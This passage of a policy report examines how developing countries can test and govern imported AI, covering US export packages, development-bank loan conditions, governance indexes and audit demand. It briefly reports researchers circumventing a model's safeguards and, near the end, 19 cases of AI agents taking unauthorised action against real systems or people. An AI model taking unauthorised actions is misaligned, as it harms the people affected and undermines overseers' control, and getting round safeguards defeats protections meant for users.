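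Commerce tightened its chip controls on the same day it announced the 33 packages. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that a new rule puts more scrutiny on sales to third-party data centres and requires licences for exports to five more countries. ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* lists them as Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. One American official could therefore offer Indonesia a package while another delays the chips for it. Priority reviews should make such delays less likely for the chosen companies, but an Indonesian ministry can't be sure of avoiding them.

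### After USAID

USAID, the American aid agency, which did not need to sell anything, published an action plan for responsible AI in 2022 and a guide to using AI in development in 2024. The US government closed USAID in 2025, ending this work and removing the American agency best suited to fund a testing team in a poor country.

Other agencies could fill part of the gap. Kratsios says the Millennium Challenge Corporation, which gives grants to poor countries, is among those with new AI programmes. The Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, is starting a Tech Prosperity Corps to help countries use imported American AI in public services. A volunteer in a Ghanaian hospital might well be the first to notice that its new diagnostic tool makes mistakes. But the volunteer's job would be to get the tool into use, and the hospital would need someone else to decide whether to switch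 it off.

Pax Silica, the American-led coalition that India joined in February, concerns the supply of technology more than its safety. The State Department launched it in December 2025. Members sign a political declaration, not a treaty, and agree to cooperate on secure supplies of minerals, chips, energy and computing, and to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that India and the United States signed a separate "AI Opportunity Partnership" at the same summit.

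The declaration would place few duties on most poor countries, because they make no chips and own no leading models. A country with important minerals has more to bargain with and could ask for computing time or training in return for its cooperation. If Pax Silica's working groups shape AI standards, countries outside the coalition will have no say in them.

### How a loan can carry rules

Development banks can attach conditions to their loans at several points. With an ordinary project loan, the World Bank pays for particular purchases and services, and can hold back part of the money until the government takes an agreed step. With a policy loan, the government takes the agreed steps before the bank pays, and the money goes into the government's general budget. In either case, the step can be passing a law or creating a regulator.

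The bank can also use procurement to promote AI safety. A ministry that spends a project loan has to follow the bank's purchasing rules, and the bank reviews the larger contracts. Its standard contract for information systems includes acceptance tests, which a system must pass before the ministry accepts it. These tests usually check that the system does what the contract specifies. If the contract specifies only that a chatbot must answer within two seconds, a chatbot that gives dangerous answers can still pass.

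The loan can also pay for technical assistance, such as lawyers to draft a regulation or trainers for a new regulator's staff. This makes the loan's conditions easier to meet, because a government may be willing to set up a regulator but have nobody who knows how to run one.

### Nigeria's identity loan

Nigeria's digital identity project used several of these tools. The World Bank approved the $430 million project, co-financed by French and European public lenders, in February 2020. It aimed to give many more Nigerians a national identity number, which meant collecting fingerprints and photographs from tens of millions of people. At the time Nigeria had a data protection regulation, issued by its IT agency, but no general data protection law. The lenders made such a law a condition for releasing part of the money.

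Nigeria's government set up a data protection bureau in February 2022. The president signed the Nigeria Data Protection Act in June 2023, more than three years after the loan's approval. The bureau then became a commission with the power to investigate and fine. The loan probably hastened the law, but legislators had already been debating data protection for years.

In July 2025 the commission fined the pay-television company MultiChoice 766 million naira, roughly $500,000, for privacy violations. It also collects registration fees from organisations that handle a lot of personal data, so it will have some income after the loan ends. It is unclear how many of its staff could examine an AI system.

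The act limits important decisions that a machine makes about a person without human involvement, and requires organisations to assess the impact of risky data processing in advance. A Nigerian whose loan application an algorithm rejects therefore has somewhere to complain. But the act doesn't require anyone to test a model's answers in Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo.

Before financing a public chatbot through a future loan, lenders could easily require the government to test it in the country's main languages and publish the results. Paying native speakers to grade the replies would take a tiny share of a $430 million project.

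### Price, conditions and testing

The two kinds of finance compare as follows.

| | American package with an EXIM loan | World Bank project loan |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the money | Interest, usually somewhat above what the US government itself pays | Little or no interest for the poorest countries, some of which get grants; more for richer borrowers |
| Choice of supplier | Mostly American companies | Companies from most countries can compete |
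| Conditions | Security, export controls and limits on suppliers | Can include laws, regulators and social safeguards |
| Who tests the system | The sellers, unless the buyer negotiates its own tests | The borrower, through the acceptance tests in its contract |

The difference in price matters for testing because first-year interest on a $10 million loan, at an assumed 5 percent, is $500,000, which would pay for a small testing team. An American package may still be the better purchase if it arrives sooner and works well. A ministry that needs software for next year's harvest can't wait the three years that Nigeria's lenders and legislators spent on a law.

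A loan condition is also mildly coercive, so it can produce a regulator that exists in law but does little. Nigeria avoided this, perhaps because the commission had its own fee income and Nigerians already wanted a law. Elsewhere, a lender could reduce the risk by paying in stages and holding back the last payment until the regulator has handled real complaints.

### Nineteen days without two models

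Buyers of American AI also depend on US government decisions, as Anthropic's customers learned in June 2026. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its more restricted model Mythos 5, when Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, according to Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic's most powerful AI models*. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell foreigners from Americans in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

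Users abroad lost access to the models on Anthropic's website, through its API and on Amazon's cloud, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). A company in Nairobi that used Fable through Amazon therefore lost access just as one that bought it directly from Anthropic did. The US Commerce Department first let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again, then lifted the controls on 30 June. Access began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

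The practical damage was probably modest. Fable had been out for only days, so few hospitals or ministries can have come to rely on it, and customers could switch to older models. Anthropic called the order disproportionate, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026). The interruption lasted longer for the Indian agencies that had lost Mythos. They still had no access to it in mid-July.

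Anthropic added a safeguard to Fable before bringing it back, and now sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anyone who tested Fable's refusals in early June would have to test them again, because the system users get has changed somewhat.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls the episode the first major case in which the United States used export controls against AI models instead of chips. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

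Foreign buyers can't easily predict such decisions. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the June order was arbitrary and followed no formal test or agreed threshold. An executive order of 2 June had required security agencies to build a benchmark of models' hacking abilities, but the benchmark is classified, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (2026). In August the administration finished a framework for reviewing advanced models before release but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. There are good reasons to keep some hacking tests secret, but the secrecy means that other countries learn nothing about how to evaluate models from the most consequential evaluations of American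 ones.

A ministry can protect itself by keeping an open-weight model on its own computers as a backup. The American programme allows this, since its packages may include open-weight models from the United States or friendly countries. The backup may be less capable than the model it replaces.

### Adoption or testing first?

Kratsios made the American case in New Delhi, arguing that the slow spread of AI holds countries back more than its dangers do, and that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out. He rejected global governance of AI and promised buyers control over what they bought: "They build it; it's yours." He also said that American companies would work with local languages and data and would not try to lock customers in.

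Some of this is right. A clinic without a doctor may gain a great deal from an imperfect AI tool, and a year spent copying the EU's AI Act would not help its patients. Grigorian also thinks poor countries can benefit from AI without costly industrial policies, though he wants them to improve governance as they adopt it.

But Kratsios's promise of ownership holds much better for a server in a ministry's basement than for a model on an American company's cloud. His assurance about standards is also hard to reconcile with Trump's order, which aims to spread American "standards, and governance models" worldwide. The order directs the State Department to look for foreign regulations that put American products at a disadvantage. Officials could treat a compulsory safety test as such a regulation, and American trade threats give a small country reason to worry about that.

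Rudra Chaudhuri, who wants India to have a working safety institute, writes in the Hindustan Times that Indian officials and executives constantly ask whether a model is safe for India and works in its languages. He adds that a benchmark is only as useful as the institution that can test against it. A seller can't settle these questions alone, because it gains from a favourable answer.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Kratsios wants AI governance to be local and told his audience that rules protecting the public help Americans trust AI. A Ghanaian testing team would also be local, and its results could help Ghanaians trust AI for the same reason. It would not require a global regulator or a long new law.

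A buyer could get much of what it needs through the contract. It could ask for the right to test the system in its own languages before paying in full, to repeat the test after every major update, and to publish the results. It could also ask for a backup model in case the US government suspends access again. Sellers competing for the first few contracts have good reason to agree, so early buyers should ask for these terms now.

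## What the nine cases share and where they differ

The right to test a system before paying for it helps a buyer only if the buyer has someone who can run the test. The table compares what recipients can now do as a result of each of the nine cases.

| Case | What suppliers provide | Who pays | What suppliers gain | What recipients gain | What recipients adopted | What recipients can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
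| Joint tests (Kenya) | Methods, software and a share of the work | Probably the lead institutes, for the most part | Kiswahili translations and human labels | Practice and a place in the network | A role in two tests | Write and mark tests in Kiswahili; no solo test on record |
| Tests for African languages | Grants and free use of models | Foundations, aid agencies and AI companies | Test data and early news of failures | Tests that fit local languages | Public benchmarks | Reuse the prompts; test open models while money lasts |
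| National and regional institutes (India, Rwanda) | Free British test software | India's government; no known funder for Rwanda's centre | Wider use of the software | A test suite for Indian conditions | India: a test suite and 13 research projects; Rwanda: only an offer so far | India: test open models; Rwanda: no test on record |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (India) | A management standard | Certified companies and the drafters' employers | Fees for certifiers | Certificates that foreign customers recognise | The whole text, unchanged | Accredit certifiers, who check processes, not models |
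| Laws like the EU AI Act | Legal text and some advice | Recipients; the EU for its advice | Familiar rules for European exporters | A ready-made structure | Peru: a binding law; Brazil and Kenya: bills | Adapt the text; little ability to check models |
| Singapore and ASEAN | Voluntary guides, free software and short exercises | Probably Singapore, for the most part | Test data and similar rules next door | Practice in red teaming | A voluntary guide | Vietnam: repeat an exercise, perhaps; Cambodia and Laos: no test of their own on record |
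| UNESCO and the UN | Readiness assessments and a proposed fund | Japan, the European Commission and the McGovern Foundation; no known pledges to the fund | Wider use of UNESCO's ethics recommendation | A list of gaps | Roadmaps and, in Chile, a new policy | Plan better; no added ability to test |
| China | Training places, help with data centres, and open models | The Chinese government and companies, at least for training and models | Diplomatic support and customers | Models that nobody can withdraw | Models and membership of WAICO | Test downloaded models, given staff and GPUs |
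| American packages and development banks | Technology, and loans with conditions | Buyers, who repay the loans | Exports for American companies; reforms that the banks want | Equipment; in Nigeria, a privacy regulator | No known buyer of a package; in Nigeria, a data protection law | Nigeria: fine companies over privacy, but not test models |

Among the nine cases, India's July pilot is the only recorded test that a recipient government ran by itself, and most of its parts asked each model just five questions. African researchers have run much larger tests, but with grants and credits that expire. Suppliers have paid for texts, courses, equipment and single projects, but none has publicly promised to pay the salaries of a recipient government's testers for several years.

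### The Global Index on Responsible AI

Nine cases are too few to show how common these patterns are. The Global Index on Responsible AI 2026 covers 135 countries. For the index, Adams and colleagues had a researcher for each country answer up to 382 questions about laws, policies and government action between November 2023 and September 2025, and a second team checked the answers.

Government policy makes up 60 percent of a country's score, civil society's involvement 10 percent, and background conditions 30 percent. Those conditions include the rule of law, the affordability of phones and computers, and the share of low-carbon energy. A country loses points if there is credible evidence that its government used AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk, such as mass biometric surveillance.

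| | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100 | 55 | 27 |
| Average number of policy topics covered, out of 17 | 11.1 | 4.7 |
| Covered topics with evidence of implementation | 66% | 45% |
| Covered topics under binding rules | 58% | 22% |

The scores exaggerate differences in AI policy, because a poor country with the same AI rules as a rich one would usually score lower on the background conditions. The percentages are more useful, but 45 percent is generous because a workshop can count as implementation. Seventy countries had run workshops or training courses to carry out their policies, while only 28 had an independent oversight body and 22 had a system for monitoring results. The Index also counts Singapore and Saudi Arabia as developing countries, so the figure for the poorest countries is probably lower. However, the Index relied on public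 evidence and may have missed work that governments did quietly.

Binding rules have spread mainly in Europe. Adams and colleagues counted 76 gains in enforceable protection between the Index's two editions, and credit 51 of them to the EU AI Act and related EU rules in 21 member states. Developing countries account for nine. That figure is hard to reconcile with Peru's regulation, which created binding duties on 13 topics according to the Index, so the total may leave out some kinds of change.

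British and Canadian aid funded the Index through AI4D, with some money from the Canadian government and the Inter-American Development Bank. Its publisher, the Global Center on AI Governance, co-leads the AI4D hub in Cape Town. The Index recommends more funding for independent research, which would benefit organisations like its publisher. But it lists Britain and Canada among the 35 countries with credible evidence of unacceptable uses of AI, so the funders don't seem to have softened its findings.

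None of the 17 policy topics is specifically about testing AI models, so a country could do well without employing any testers. Public procurement, which could give ministries a reason to ask for tests, is among the weakest topics. Only 26 percent of countries have a policy on buying AI fairly and accountably.

### Evaluation bodies in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues looked more directly at who tests AI, studying rules for general-purpose AI in twenty "middle powers", places that matter as markets or regulators but have no developer of the most advanced models. Seven are developing or recently developing countries: Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa. Eleven of the twenty have a body for evaluating AI, but none of these bodies has a duty to monitor breaches of its jurisdiction's prohibitions. Of the eleven, only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

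In Schwab and colleagues' view, the problem outside the EU is more a lack of authority than a lack of ability. Of the 127 prohibitions they recorded, 56 percent don't specify who should notice a breach. Only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation are in binding law, and most of the 136 let organisations assess themselves. The study is inconsistent about whether South Korea, like the EU, requires developers to test their riskiest models.

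This diagnosis applies best to rich countries, because ten of the eleven bodies belong to rich jurisdictions. The other, India's, has no permanent testing team. Kenya's institute has permanent testers, and its staff have helped test AI agents, but it isn't among the eleven. Schwab and colleagues probably left it out because they recorded only bodies that a law or policy document names, and didn't check staff or budgets.

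Older regulators often have more influence than the new institutes. A bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence, even though the guidance is not a law. In Chile, the consumer agency merely recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. According to an expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed, chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. But a central bank has no such power over the foreign developers whose models its banks use.

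### Capacity, bargaining power or demand?

One explanation for weak adoption is that governments lack the specialists, equipment and money to apply the rules they copy. If this is right, recipients would skip even the tests that need nobody's permission, and would do more as they became richer or better trained. Kenya fits this explanation because it has not publicly repeated even the multilingual test, which would be cheap to rerun. Laos and Rwanda also fit, since Laos has no known testing team and specialists are scarce in Rwanda.

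The shortage of testers begins long before recruitment. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 70 percent of children in low- and middle-income countries can't read and understand a simple text by age ten. They also note that top AI researchers often move abroad for better pay and equipment.

But capacity doesn't explain India's case well, since India has plenty of engineers and GPUs yet no permanent testing team. Capacity also doesn't explain why rich countries set up evaluation institutes and then gave them no power to act on their findings.

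Vilas Dhar, who wrote one of the Index's forewords, instead blames a lack of bargaining power. In Dhar's view, governments hesitate to impose binding rules on companies whose technology they depend on and can't replace. If so, even a well-staffed country will struggle to get access to closed models, and rules will be weakest where they burden foreign suppliers. India's loss of access to Claude Mythos fits the first prediction, and American tariff threats make the second plausible.

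Dhar points to Peru's AI law and Uruguay's law on platform work as proof that developing countries have the necessary legal skill. The laws also count against his bargaining-power explanation, because neither country has much bargaining power and both passed binding rules. Uruguay's law entitles platform workers to a written explanation of automated decisions that affect their working conditions. A delivery platform needs workers in Montevideo to operate there, which gives the government some leverage over it, whereas an AI developer can serve Uruguayan users from California. Bargaining power therefore explains the difficulty of regulating distant developers better than it explains the general shortage of binding rules.

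It explains even less about how governments treat their own systems. A ministry doesn't need a foreign company's consent to publish a list of the algorithms it uses, but only 18 percent of the countries in the Index require such disclosure. In Brazil and Kenya, too, the best-documented obstacles to AI laws have been domestic.

Another explanation, from Galdon Clavell and Magaard's *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (2026), is that nobody with power over AI projects both requires independent evaluation and pays for it. They argue that evaluation capacity develops when there is paid demand for it. They found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia over ten years, while Latin America's public sector alone had 234 documented algorithms. Some governments have money for AI but spend little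 of it on checks. Brazil's national plan, for example, commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, with less than half of 1 percent for oversight.

Both authors work with Eticas, an auditing organisation that would gain if funders required audits, but their experience is still informative. Eticas worked with Germany's GIZ to assess thirteen systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, including a chatbot for farmers and a landslide warning system, and found something worth fixing in every one. These were small projects on modest budgets. The assessments happened because GIZ chose to pay for them, and teams that followed the advice received no certificate or advantage in bidding for contracts.

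Two kinds of assessment have developed differently in India. Exporters wanted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and India's accreditation board gained international recognition in that field within about 13 months of India's adoption of the standard. The safety institute has no customers waiting for its results, and officials were still discussing its status almost two years after the government announced it. The difference is partly because the accreditation board already existed and checking a company's procedures is easier than testing a model. Even so, the contrast supports the idea that people build capacity when somebody needs the result.

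A requirement works only if ignoring it has consequences. New York City requires employers that use hiring algorithms to have them audited for bias, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5 percent of the employers covered published an audit. Medical journal editors had more success in 2005, when they made registration of clinical trials a condition of publication. Registrations on ClinicalTrials.gov, an American database, tripled within two years. Researchers needed to publish in the journals, much as a ministry needs the next instalment of a World Bank loan. But Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of no major funder of AI in developing countries that makes independent evaluation a binding condition.

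Demand can't fully replace capacity. Galdon Clavell and Magaard themselves call state capacity the hardest constraint they encounter. A landslide warning in Rwanda is useful only if officials can get it to the village and help people leave.

Lenders could find out which shortage matters most. The World Bank, for example, could require a published local-language test before making the final payment on each of ten chatbot projects. If ministries then found local testers and produced good tests, the main shortage was probably demand for testing. If they had to hire foreign firms for all the work, it was skills, and if developers refused to let anyone test, it was bargaining power. The answer would probably vary by country, which is a reason not to give every recipient the same help.

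### Which risks are worth testing?

Even with more demand for tests, countries would still have to decide what to test. Liz Orembo wants more attention paid to the harms that institutions cause when they use AI. She argues that international safety proposals assume working courts, data protection authorities and an active press. A company's transparency report can lead to an investigation or a lawsuit in a country that has these institutions, but Orembo warns that it may achieve nothing where they are weak.

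An Eticas audit of a child-welfare system in Latin America shows how a model can test well and still mislead its users. The system scores 3.9 million children by risk so that local offices can decide whom to help first. It scored 0.94 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well it ranks children. But the outcome it predicts, entry into a programme that separates a child from the family, affects only about 3 in 1,000 children, so most of that score came from correctly ranking children who were never at risk. At the threshold that triggers alerts, the system missed about one in four of the children who were separated.

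Another problem was that the developers chose separation as the outcome because their model could predict it best, although many abused or neglected children never enter such a programme. The system also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the developers had left out of the training data. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't name the country, so outsiders can't check these findings. They say the institutions that commissioned the audit received it in March 2020 and never released it.

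Sometimes a system can be abused even if its model is perfectly accurate. In Buenos Aires, a court ordered experts to examine a facial recognition system that the law allowed only for finding fugitives. The experts found that it had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list.

One reason to test the models themselves is that their dangers cross borders. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. A developer's choices about training data and safeguards determine whether a model will produce them, and if it will, anyone with access to it, in any country, can make them. Agents are a newer worry. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. A Kenyan bank is just as exposed to such an agent as a British one, and may have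 fewer people able to stop it.

The joint tests and the African benchmarks found that safeguards can also be weaker in the languages that recipients speak. Even a country with good courts and careful officials can't use them to fix a chatbot that helps fraudsters in Kiswahili.

Countries could resolve much of this dispute by dividing the work. Kenya would gain little by repeating British tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Those tests need rare expertise, and a model that fails them in Britain is dangerous in Kenya too. A model that passes in English may still fail in Kiswahili, so Kenya should check the safeguards in that language. It should also examine how its own welfare offices and lenders use AI, because no foreign institute is likely to do that. This division works only if the countries with advanced testers share enough of their results, but some of the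 most important American tests are secret.

Tests of AI in use also need access, often to the government's own systems. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to link people's records, but it could not get access and published its methods and human rights findings instead. Orembo proposes a regional institute under the African Union that would pool experts and involve the civil society groups that often hear of harms first. The institute might be more willing than a national agency to criticise a ministry, but like any regional centre, it would depend on member states for access to their systems.

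### Lessons from cybersecurity

Donors and international organisations have spent more than a decade building cybersecurity capacity in developing countries. One of their main tools is the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations, which its developers and partners have used more than 120 times in over 85 countries. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) describes how it works. Assessors hold workshops with officials, regulators, companies and civil society groups, then rate the country's institutions in five areas, including law and education, on a five-stage scale from "start-up" to "dynamic". The ratings influence how donors spend hundreds of millions of dollars.

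A country can do well on public awareness for running a national campaign, even if few people heard or understood it. Albayaydh and Flechais give the hypothetical example of a domestic worker in Amman. Jordan has a data protection law and a cybersecurity strategy, but the worker may not know that a camera in the living room streams to somebody's phone, or where to complain about it. They also cite interviews with 26 migrant domestic workers in China, who had little practical use for the data protection law meant to cover them. In Uganda, case studies found that national plans had advanced faster than the work of putting them into practice.

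This evidence shows that the ratings miss important things, but it doesn't show that the aid failed. Testing that would require comparing, for example, fraud losses or recovery times after attacks in countries that received different amounts of help. AI donors could plan for such a comparison now by recording how public AI systems perform before funding training.

AI assessments already have the same weakness. UNESCO's questionnaire and the Global Index mostly cover what governments and organisations have set up, not what happens to a patient who uses a public chatbot. The rankings also don't agree well with one another. Albayaydh and Flechais cite a comparison of seven AI readiness indexes that found average correlations of only 33 to 47 percent, so a donor's choice of index could change which countries receive help. Interviews with a few hundred of a chatbot's users would add information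 that none of these rankings provides, such as whether people understood the answers, whether the advice was right and whether they knew where to report a mistake.

Governments can also build on their existing cybersecurity agencies. India's CERT-In required organisations to report certain cyber incidents within six hours, and its guidance now includes AI-assisted attacks among them, as Schwab and colleagues note. India could do this quickly because the agency and the reporting channel already existed. But a chatbot recommending the wrong medicine is not a network intrusion, so nobody would have to report it to CERT-In. A health regulator would need its own reporting rule for such errors, and staff who can tell whether the model, the translation or the clinic was at fault.
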